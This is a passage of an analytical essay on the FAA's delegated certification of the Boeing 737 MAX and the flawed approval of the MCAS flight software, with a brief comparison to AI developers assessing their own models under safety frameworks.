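# Delegated Certification and Industry Self-Assessment: The Boeing 737 MAX and AI Oversight

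## Why governments let companies certify their own products

Certification is the formal decision that a product meets a set of safety rules. The law requires it before many dangerous products, including aircraft, can be sold or used. The agency in charge often has too few experts to examine everything itself, so it may authorise a company, or some of the company's employees, to grant approvals on its behalf and under its supervision. This is called delegated certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has relied on it for decades and used it in certifying Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight software called MCAS pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. Governments that want to check artificial intelligence now have the same shortage of experts and some of the same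 choices.

A government can learn whether a product is safe from four kinds of people:

- Its own engineers and inspectors. Before the FAA certifies a new airliner, FAA pilots fly it to check the manufacturer's figures.
- Company employees who act for the government. Boeing had 1,399 of them when the Special Committee (2020), a panel of five aviation experts that the US Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes, reviewed the FAA's methods.
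- An outside assessor, which is a separate organisation that the company usually hires. A firm that wants to sell pacemakers in the European Union must go to a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated for the task.
- The company itself, speaking in its own name. This is self-assessment. American carmakers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the government buys some of the cars afterwards and tests them.

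Critics of the FAA often treat delegated certification and self-assessment as the same thing, and the agency objects. "We do not allow self-certification of any kind," Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 (*Senate Hearing 116-353*). Legally, a Boeing employee who signs for the FAA must apply the FAA's policies, and the FAA can take that authority away, while a carmaker's engineer answers only to the company. How much this difference matters in practice depends on whether an employee can follow FAA policy when the employer objects.

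### How a design gets its certificate

The FAA separately certifies an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it, and each finished aircraft. The design approval, called the type certificate, is the one that matters for the 737 MAX. The Special Committee's account of the process, which uses the MAX as its example, can be summarized in six steps.

1. Application. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the design, with most attention to whatever is new, and applies. Boeing did so in January 2012. It asked for an amendment to the certificate of the existing 737, so the review covered only what Boeing had changed and what those changes affected.
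2. Agreed rules. The FAA settles which regulations the design must meet, a list known as the certification basis. If a novel feature falls outside the existing regulations, the FAA writes a "special condition", a rule for that one design. Boeing and the FAA fixed the basis for the MAX in February 2014, two years after the application.
3. Certification plans. The company proposes how it will prove compliance with each rule, by which analysis, inspection or test. The MAX had 93 detailed plans. The FAA decides at this stage which approvals its own engineers will keep, the retained items, and which it will delegate.
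4. Tests and analysis. The company does the engineering work, from calculations and laboratory tests to flights. Inspectors check that the parts on test match the drawings. The FAA took part in 133 of the 297 certification test flights of the MAX, Elwell told the senators.
5. Findings of compliance. Someone with the FAA's authority looks at the evidence for each requirement and finds that the design meets it.
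6. Certificate. A final board confirms that nothing in the plans is outstanding, the company signs a statement that it has complied with every applicable rule, and the FAA issues the certificate. The MAX received its certificate in March 2017.

These steps overlap a good deal. Boeing began its flight tests in January 2016, and the FAA accepted the detailed plans that November, four months before it issued the certificate.

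The applicant shows compliance, and the FAA finds compliance if the evidence is good enough. The manufacturer does this work and remains legally responsible for compliance whether or not the FAA delegates anything, so every type certificate has always involved a large element of self-assessment. Delegation changes the fifth step. For a delegated item, Boeing employees produce the evidence and a Boeing employee, acting for the FAA, judges whether it is good enough.

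Some judgements always stay with the government. According to the Special Committee, designees (people and organisations that act for the FAA) may not approve unproven technologies, exemptions, special conditions, departures from FAA policy, or claims that a design is equally safe without following the written rule. The FAA can delegate almost everything else if it trusts the company.

### From appointed engineers to company units

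Private individuals have examined aircraft for the US government since at least 1927, according to the history in the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that set up the present system. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began to appoint individual designees. The most relevant here are the Designated Engineering Representatives, engineers who could approve technical work. Some were consultants and others worked for manufacturers. Boeing used its own on parts of the 707 in the 1950s. The FAA chose each representative, and each has an FAA advisor who watches some of the work, reads the paperwork and gives a rating of "satisfactory", "needs improvement" or "unsatisfactory".

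The industry grew faster than the agency. In the 1950s the government created the first programme that delegated to an organisation instead of a person, for makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It added a programme in the 1960s that let repair stations approve alterations, one in 1978 for major repairs, and another in the 1980s for organisations that inspect aircraft. According to a 1993 government audit, the FAA's certification work had grown fivefold over fifty years.

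The FAA's power to delegate comes from a short provision that Congress wrote into the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 and later moved, without changing its substance, to section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. It allows the head of the FAA to delegate to a qualified private person any matter related to issuing a certificate, or to the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires. Under FAA rules, a "person" can be a company. The authority still belongs to the FAA, which can withdraw the delegation at any time and for any reason. A company that loses its delegation cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals over FAA certificates, because a delegation is not a certificate. While they do delegated work, designees are, in the FAA's words, "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations that employ them".

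In 2005 the FAA combined its various company delegation programmes into one, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company that receives the authority is the ODA holder. Its ODA unit consists of two or more people, here called unit members, who make the approvals. The company must write a procedures manual for the FAA to approve, and the unit must follow it. The 2005 rule also opened the scheme to organisations that held no FAA certificate of their own and allowed the FAA to delegate many more kinds of approval.

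The change that later mattered most was that the new rule let the company pick the signers. The FAA planned to review the company's choices at first. Boeing, Piper and the manufacturers' trade association objected that reviewing individuals contradicted the rule's purpose of supervising an organisation's procedures and leaving its people to the organisation. The FAA kept the review, but only until a company had shown that it could choose well, and it expected that experienced companies might one day select unit members without FAA review. When two engine makers asked whether appointments would need renewing, the FAA answered that unit members "are not considered appointed by the FAA".

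Fourteen of the 36 people and organisations who commented on the proposal opposed it, including two unions that represent FAA employees. One commenter predicted that supervising systems would lead to less specific technical oversight and eventually reduce safety. The FAA replied that the change would improve safety by letting its staff focus on more critical tasks. Neither side had much evidence about very large manufacturers. The FAA cited its good experience with the existing delegated organisations, and its critics cited a handful of designee programmes that had gone wrong.

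Boeing moved to an ODA in 2009, having already used the older company programmes on aircraft such as the 777-300ER. The Special Committee counted 1,399 members in Boeing's unit, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. That was more than the entire staff of the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, which had about 1,340 people to oversee the design and production of every civil aircraft in the country.

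Day-to-day supervision moved to Boeing along with selection. An FAA team oversees the Boeing unit, with a detailed audit every two years and a yearly review by each team member in his or her own speciality. The unit oversees its individual members, so an engineer who once answered to a named FAA advisor now answers to colleagues at Boeing. The Special Committee, which strongly favoured delegation, still asked the FAA to clarify how and when its specialists and the unit members should talk to each other directly, which had been clear under the older arrangement.

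Congress also pushed for more delegation for years, then partly reversed itself. In an act of 5 October 2018 it told the FAA to ensure "full utilization" of the authority it had delegated under the programme. The first MAX crash happened 24 days later. In December 2020 Congress deleted those words, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show, and gave the FAA some control over who the signers are. Since January 2022, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code has required FAA approval for each new member of the unit at a company that designs aircraft, engines or propellers. The FAA must approve or refuse within 30 days and may not pass the decision back to the company. The company still proposes the candidates and pays them.

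### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue first that the people who understand a new flight system best are the ones who built it. FAA engineers often come from industry, but the Special Committee reported a belief, shared inside and outside the agency, that they lose touch with the newest technology the longer they work for the regulator. Using designees lets the FAA draw on people who still work in the field. It had about 7,500 designees in 2020, more than five for every member of its certification staff. The agency could not easily hire such people instead, because manufacturers pay more, as the Washington think tank Brookings noted in *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*.

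Delegation also reduces delays, because a company with its own unit does not have to wait for an FAA engineer. Elwell described the greater control over schedules as a benefit of the ODA. Shorter delays can save lives if new aircraft are safer than the ones they replace, since a backlog at the regulator keeps the old ones flying. Delegation lets the FAA's few experts leave routine parts such as seat brackets to unit members and concentrate on novel control systems, provided that someone has correctly identified which work is routine.

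One argument for delegation is that it saves the government money. At the March 2019 hearing, Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas asked how the FAA would manage without designated companies. Elwell answered that without ODA the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and about $1.8 billion. He did not specify a period, but AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019) gives the figure as $1.8 billion a year. An annual figure is plausible because it comes to $180,000 per employee, about what an engineer's salary and overheads might cost for a year.

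Elwell gave the estimate in a single sentence and did not explain how it was calculated. It assumes the government would end the ODA, though it could instead keep the ODA and retain many more items. Delegation also doesn't save the full $1.8 billion, because companies pay for their units and, as the FAA acknowledged in 2005, may pass the cost on to customers. Spread across the roughly 1 billion passengers who fly in the United States each year, the full sum is about $1.80 each, which many would probably pay without complaint. Hiring the 10,000 people would be harder, because that is more than seven times the existing certification staff, and the FAA would have to recruit most of them from the companies whose work they would be checking.

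The strongest evidence for the system is the safety record it helped produce. The Special Committee put deaths on air carriers at 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year and 0.6 in 2019. Elwell said the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 95 percent since 1997. Delegation expanded throughout those years, so at the very least, letting company employees sign for the government does not lead quickly to disaster.

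This safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than its defenders suggest. The Special Committee credited technology, training, procedures and oversight together, and nobody has isolated the contribution of delegation. The starting year also makes the improvement look larger, because two crashes in 1996, of a ValuJet airliner in May and a TWA airliner in July, killed 340 people. The 2019 figure of 0.6 deaths per 100 million passengers, or about six deaths among roughly a billion passengers, leaves out the accidents that prompted the review. Both MAX crashes fell in that fiscal year and killed 346 people, but they are not counted because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. Aircraft with FAA-approved designs fly all over the world, so American accident rates can miss failures of American certification.

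Another argument for delegation is that aircraft makers have unusually good reasons to be careful, a view Brookings attributed to some analysts. Crashes tend to happen soon after the mistake, and investigations are thorough enough to establish who was responsible, so a company that skimps on safety will face the consequences. If that is right, it is safer to let a manufacturer's employees stand in for the government in aviation than in an industry where harm takes decades to appear. The MAX is a reason not to rely on this argument too heavily, because Boeing had all of these incentives but was also hurrying to match its rival, Airbus.

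Canada and the European Union also use a form of delegation, and Elwell told the senators that the European agency relies on it much more than the FAA does. American regulators outside aviation do something comparable. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, has moved parts of hog inspection from government workers to slaughterhouse employees.

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut was not persuaded. At the same hearing he accused the FAA of doing "safety on the cheap" and objected that manufacturers choose, hire, pay and can fire the people who make the critical decisions. Brookings was more measured, arguing that delegation can bring real benefits but is more likely to go wrong when the company gains by keeping things from the regulator, when the subject is too complex for the regulator to follow, when the agency is short of staff, and when the company has political influence.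 The main weakness in the case for delegation is that two of those conditions, complexity and short staffing, are also the usual reasons for delegating. An agency that delegates because it lacks experts will also lack experts to supervise the delegation, and the shortage can get worse because engineers who no longer do the detailed work gradually lose the ability to judge it. Delegation therefore saves money safely only if the government keeps enough skilled people to notice a bad approval, and the FAA's estimate of 10,000 does not show how many that is.

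Governments that want to check AI must weigh the same costs when dealing with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of these companies have written safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models and what they will do if the tests show danger, for example that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023. This is self-assessment, because the developer writes the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results. A government that wanted an independent assessment would need researchers whom developers pay far more than a civil service can, early access to unreleased models, and enough computing power to test them properly. The developers' staff already have the models, the computers and years of experience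 using them. Relying on them costs a government little more than the salaries of the officials who read the results, and the developer pays for the rest, as Boeing pays its unit members.

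## How the 737 MAX flight software was approved

In 2011 Airbus was offering airlines a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft in response, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the need for MCAS to that decision. The 737 dates from 1967, when passengers often boarded by stairs, and it sits close to the ground. The engines on the 737 NG, the version before the MAX, cleared the runway by only 17 inches. Bigger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

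This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls, or loses its lift. On the MAX, adding thrust when the nose was already high pushed it higher still. Pilots also noticed that the control column's resistance slackened as they pulled back during the wind-up turn, a high-speed test manoeuvre that the FAA requires. Under FAA rules, the resistance has to change smoothly. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, and it then chose software.

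MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second to lower the nose. Pilots could oppose it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but MCAS then reset and could start again. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

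The FAA (2022) listed three safety issues in MCAS itself: its reliance on a single sensor, the reset that produced repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser. All three were in the design the agency certified on 8 March 2017.

### Whether MCAS counted as new

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA, dates Boeing's initial application to January 2012. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives 30 June, perhaps for a later filing. The FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review after the second crash, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

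Because Boeing was amending an old certificate, the FAA concentrated on significant changes and relied on Boeing to identify them. In mid-2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system, existing software that also moved the stabiliser. According to an email summarising their meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". A unit member agreed to the plan, and the House staff found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

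Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if pilots of the older 737 had to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this one contract.

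The label also had a more innocent justification. MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, and Boeing had already put a version of it on a military tanker based on the 767, so its engineers did not regard it as novel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed. The MAX version differed a good deal from the tanker's, and it used the stabiliser to change how the control column felt to the pilot, a use the regulations had never covered. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had understood this, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document in which the agency and the manufacturer settle how to handle an unusual feature.

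Boeing did not flag MCAS as significant, and the FAA "did not focus on the system", according to the inspector general (quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*).

### How a reaction time decided the number of sensors

A manufacturer has to rate how bad each possible failure of a system would be. This rating, called the hazard classification, has four main classes, each with a limit on the probability of the failure per hour of flight.

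| Class | Typical effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the pilots and a clear loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps with a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

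No single fault can be allowed to cause a catastrophic failure, however rare the fault is, so a system that could destroy the aircraft cannot depend on one sensor. For the other classes of failure, one sensor can be acceptable if it is reliable enough.

Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor. It rated an erroneous activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. Because it rated neither of these as catastrophic, the rules allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

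These ratings depended on how quickly pilots would respond. When FAA test pilots try out a malfunction, they wait before correcting it, to allow for the time an airline pilot would need. The guidance usually gives one second to notice the problem and three to react. Manufacturers had come to treat these four seconds as a fact about pilots that they could design around. For MCAS the sum is short:

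0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

Boeing reasoned that a pilot could easily overcome a stabiliser movement of about one degree. It assumed that the crew would then rebalance the aircraft, so further unwanted activations would be no worse than the first. Boeing therefore did not treat repeated activations as a separate hazard.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for research supporting the four-second response time and found none. The three-second part dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely than they do now. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while a crew on a routine flight may first have to work out which of several alarms matters. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor sets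 off several alarms, and Boeing did not test MCAS failures together with them before certification.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". The finding appeared in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS requirements between 2015 and 2018. The House staff found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it, and Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents.

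This one test was not enough to settle the matter, since the pilot may have been slow that day. But it was a reason to test many more pilots, because the failure's classification depended heavily on how quickly crews respond. If ordinary crews respond in four seconds, an unwanted activation is a manageable nuisance and one sensor is enough, but if a fair number of them need ten, the failure is classed as catastrophic and the design is illegal.

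Two other parts of the analysis also made the design look safer. The first concerns the hazardous case, where the limit is 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Boeing took a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, and multiplied it by the probability of the fault:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The fault itself could therefore happen once in 10,000 flight hours, about three years of flying for one airliner, and still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not a standard industry approach. The panel believed the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which test flights to make.

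Boeing's analysis of combined failures was also incomplete, because it covered only the worst sensor failure, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic and considered it extremely improbable, so it did not redo the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore overlooked a much more likely event, a single faulty sensor on an otherwise working aircraft, which occurred on both flights that crashed.

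### The redesign of March 2016

During test flights, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably at low speed when it was close to a stall, so it extended MCAS to cover this. Air pushes less hard on the stabiliser when the aircraft is slow, so the software had to move the stabiliser further. MCAS could now move it up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from 0.6 degrees.

The new limit made the pilots' reaction time matter more to how far the nose went down. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the old version stopped by itself after a little over two seconds, while the new one could run for more than nine. MCAS could also now act at low speed in steady flight, as in the minutes after take-off.

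On 30 March 2016 the head of the MAX programme and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the redesign. Teal later told the House staff that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it. He had relied on the engineers' advice, although none of them formally reported to him.

Boeing added the low-speed values to the software requirements in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C, the last version that worked only at high speed. Boeing did not revise the system safety assessment, and neither the certification plans nor the preliminary safety assessment described the low-speed function. Boeing's reason was that high speed was the critical case.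 With this argument, Boeing did not account for the tail movement now being four times as large, although the argument is reasonable if one considers only the force on the tail, since a given movement has a greater effect at high speed.

Hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, which tells airline pilots how the aircraft's systems work. He said that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which fairly described the version before the redesign. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two requests, a question that later mattered in the criminal case against the company.

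Boeing had also dropped a 2012 idea for a cockpit light to signal an MCAS failure, and used the existing speed trim light instead. Without the light or the manual entry, pilots had little chance of knowing that the system existed. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted training without a simulator for pilots moving from the older 737, and estimated that they could finish the computer course in about two hours.

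FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been changed to move the stabiliser further, according to the inspector general's findings as reported in Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). This information did not reach the officials who judged pilot training or the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. In late 2016, some of the final flight-control tests used the older, weaker MCAS because Boeing was still updating it, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The FAA focused on parts it considered riskier, such as the engines and the landing gear.

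Several people inside Boeing questioned the safety of MCAS before the MAX was certified. In December 2015 a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to balance the aircraft, a unit member raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but Boeing's test pilots discounted these concerns. When another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue, a colleague replied that they were not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The House staff found that the unit member's 2016 concerns never reached the FAA, which certified the MAX nine months after that test flight.

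### The crashes and the FAA's risk estimate

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain's log entry did not mention the stabiliser movement or how the crew had stopped it.

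The following morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Both captains had flown more than 5,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience is a poor explanation for their part in the accidents, though the Ethiopian first officer had flown only 207 hours on them.

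The FAA had a little over four months to act between the crashes. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a stabiliser that moves by itself. The FAA had named MCAS in a draft of the order but deleted the name. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. FAA leaders said they did not have the data to justify grounding it.

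The decision was less reckless than the total suggests. If the fleet flew for 30 years, the estimate averages one crash every two years, with fewer at first because airlines had only a few hundred of the aircraft. That would have made a crash fairly unlikely in the months before Boeing finished the correction. But the first MAX crashed only 17 months after airlines began flying it, a much worse record than the estimate implied for a small, new fleet. The interim measure also depended, as before, on pilots recognising the fault and responding correctly.

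The FAA did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, and it never finalised the resulting document, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The agency grounded the aircraft on 13 March, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

### What the investigators concluded

The investigators agreed that Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the certification process, but they disagreed about what that meant.

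The Joint Authorities Technical Review faulted the certification process itself. Boeing had shown compliance one regulation at a time, and no one had assessed MCAS as a complete function of the whole aircraft. The panel held that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator is engaged enough, but that the FAA was not engaged enough on the MAX. It reported signs of undue pressure on unit members but did not accuse Boeing of deliberate concealment.

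A second report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, in 2021, put more weight on what the FAA did not know. It found a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and attributed it to weak guidance on adding new technology to old aircraft and to poor communication. *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (AIN, 2020) describes an earlier report that also faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the MCAS changes. The inspector general was more critical of delegation than the panel was, finding that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations, but the inspector general still lists two as open, including one to update the rule for changed aircraft.

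The House staff gave the harshest assessment. They described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, blamed pressure to keep costs down and meet the schedule, and attributed the FAA's conduct to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. They also drew the opposite lesson from the finding of compliance, arguing that the rules needed to be fixed if a model that met them could crash twice in five months.

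Some of the difference comes from the evidence each group had. The House staff had about 600,000 pages of records, including Boeing's internal emails, and conducted two dozen official interviews. The international panel spent two weeks on Boeing's compliance documents and had no access to what FAA staff had heard in briefings about MCAS. Emails are much better evidence of motive than compliance documents, so the House report is the better source on why Boeing downplayed MCAS. The panel had more engineering expertise and no partisan interest, so it is more reliable on whether the analysis was sound.

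Boeing rejected the charge of concealment in a September 2020 letter, saying that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name over many years and had described it as new. The House staff themselves accepted that Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS from regulators. Boeing's account and the charge can both be true, because Boeing could have told the FAA about MCAS without telling it that the system had become four times as powerful.

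The committee's Republicans did not help write the House report. Their public position dates from that June, when Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the committee, and Garret Graves, his counterpart on its aviation panel, responded to the inspector general's timeline. In a statement reproduced in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, they said that the FAA had followed its process and had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. Their account fits the evidence on reaction times well, but it does not explain why Boeing did not share its ten-second test result outside the company.

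### Which failures came from delegation

Old rules account for the most basic errors, which would have happened even if the FAA had kept every approval for itself. The four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, and an FAA engineer would probably have accepted it from Boeing without question. The rule for changed aircraft directed reviewers to each change and the parts it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside that rule because Boeing had carried them over from the older 737 and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The FAA had also failed to act on a 2001 advisory committee proposal to modernise its guidance on system safety.

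The test result and the redesign are mainly cases of Boeing withholding information. Direct review would have helped only to the extent that FAA engineers asked for more than Boeing sent. The FAA received the safety analysis late and in summary form, and the assumptions behind it stayed in internal Boeing documents. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the papers Boeing submitted would not have shown FAA specialists which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The rules were also part of the problem, because they apparently did not require Boeing to disclose the ten-second result.

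Some failures were the FAA's alone. Its flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become stronger, but its training officials did not. The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash also had nothing to do with delegation. Direct testing by the government does not remove a company's influence either. When the FAA later used simulators to measure how fast pilots respond to an MCAS failure, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the tests, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff.

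The clearest failure of delegation itself was that people with a duty to the FAA knew things that the FAA did not. At least four unit members knew of the ten-second test, and others had agreed to the plan to play down MCAS or had worried about the sensor. Without delegation, they would have been ordinary Boeing engineers with no duty to tell the FAA anything. Delegation therefore gave the FAA a possible source of warnings, but Boeing's rules and working environment made that source nearly useless. Its procedures, for example, required unit members to try to settle difficulties inside the unit before going to the agency.

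Delegation also removed a reviewer from outside the company. The FAA originally kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but handed them to Boeing's unit later in the project. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This assumes that the FAA, whose Boeing office was short of experienced engineers, would have found the time and obtained the details. It is still plausible, because an engineer with no stake in the MAX's schedule needed only to ask what would happen if the one sensor MCAS relied on failed, as a member of Boeing's unit had in 2015.

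## Deciding which approvals to hand over

Early in the MAX programme, the FAA reserved MCAS's safety documents for its own engineers, and late in the programme it passed them to Boeing's unit. No regulation required either choice. The government always keeps a few judgements, such as those on special conditions and exemptions, but for nearly everything else the FAA decides project by project how far to involve its own staff.

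### How the FAA chooses what to keep

FAA staff consider how dangerous it would be to wrongly find that a part met the rules, and how far they trust the designees who would make that finding on the FAA's behalf. The Special Committee quotes the FAA's order on type certification, under which the value of staff involvement "decreases when appropriate trust and designee capability exists" and increases when the designee is inexperienced. Staff also weigh the complexity of the requirement and the service record of earlier models. On the MAX, much of the assessment was based on Boeing's documented performance.

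This is a sensible way to treat routine work. Boeing had designed landing gear for decades, so its record was good evidence about its next landing gear, but much weaker evidence about a function it had never put on an airliner.

The FAA gets most of the information it uses to decide which approvals to delegate from the manufacturer. Boeing briefed the FAA, listed its changes and proposed the certification plans, and FAA staff then judged which items carried the most risk. They could ask for more information, but the regulations do not require a manufacturer to tell the FAA what assumptions its design depends on. According to the Special Committee, the critical assumptions come out in practice when the FAA and the manufacturer discuss how to prove compliance. On the MAX, many of them appeared only in Boeing's internal documents.

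Boeing told the FAA very little about MCAS in 2012. A 482-slide presentation at a technical briefing that May mentioned it in two lines of text, according to the inspector general's findings reported in Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing's application listed 12 significant changes, including a reshaped tailcone and a longer nose-gear strut, while MCAS came under "system revisions". House staff found that a fuller list of 201 changes in June mentioned MCAS only briefly, as a software change.

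The hazard classification increases the FAA's dependence on Boeing. Boeing rates how bad a failure would be, and the rating determines how thoroughly Boeing must analyse that failure. FAA staff then judge the risk partly from that analysis. When the rating is low, they receive less documentation and have less reason to ask for more, so they are unlikely to see details that might show that the rating is wrong. In its reply to the inspector general, the FAA said its process "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers".

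The Joint Authorities Technical Review found it unclear how items were selected to go to the FAA's Boeing office. Other aviation authorities have published guidelines, and typically ask to see anything that is critical, is novel or has caused trouble before. Novelty is probably the easiest of these for a regulator to check. Its engineers can compare the new aircraft with the old one, but they need the company's analysis to know what is critical. Comparing MCAS with the military tanker's version would also have shown how much Boeing had changed it.

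### How delegation grew on the MAX

According to the Special Committee, the FAA initially kept 58 of the 93 detailed certification plans for the MAX and delegated 35 (38 percent). It also kept 67 of the 129 flight-test plans. The FAA delegated more of the certification plans as the work went on, which the committee considered typical of a large project because FAA staff grow more comfortable with the design.

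When the FAA delegates acceptance of a plan, a Boeing employee acting for the agency decides, before any evidence exists, whether the proof Boeing proposes would be good enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that the FAA does not appear to delegate this decision widely, though the review had not surveyed other companies exhaustively. The decision may matter more than the percentages, because if the employee accepts a weak plan, the aircraft can pass every test in it without anyone examining the right failure.

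Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency had at first kept oversight of MCAS because it was a new device on an amended certificate. He said the FAA delegated it to Boeing once the agency was confident that Boeing had the expertise, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Had 737 MCAS Oversight; Delegated It To Boeing*.

Somebody at the FAA did recognise MCAS as new. But keeping an approval at the FAA helps only if an engineer there studies the item, and the FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the first crash. The FAA also had a weak reason for handing the approval to Boeing. Confidence in Boeing's expertise is a reason to trust its calculations, but the FAA engineers' understanding of the system was out of date. The FAA handed over the approval late, probably after the March 2016 redesign, which Boeing had not told the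 engineers about.

The FAA may have delegated approvals to Boeing as much because it lacked staff as because it trusted the company. HeraldNet reported in 2019 that the FAA, citing a lack of funding and resources, had given Boeing a growing share of certification work over the years. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the agency to employ enough experienced engineers that a shortage would not limit which approvals it kept. This suggests they did not think trust alone drove the decisions.

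The Special Committee nonetheless concluded that the FAA had chosen its level of involvement appropriately for every part of the plan. Its members were reviewing procedure and described their approach as collaborative, not investigatory, so the conclusion mostly means that staff followed the FAA's guidance. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in February 2021 that the FAA still had no risk-based approach to overseeing company units.

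### How the MAX kept a certificate from 1967

Boeing modified the 737 instead of replacing it partly because of cost. The House staff cite an analyst's 2011 estimate of about $3 billion to put new engines on the old aircraft, compared with about $10 billion to build a new one. A modified aircraft also faces a narrower review, under a regulation the industry calls the Changed Product Rule.

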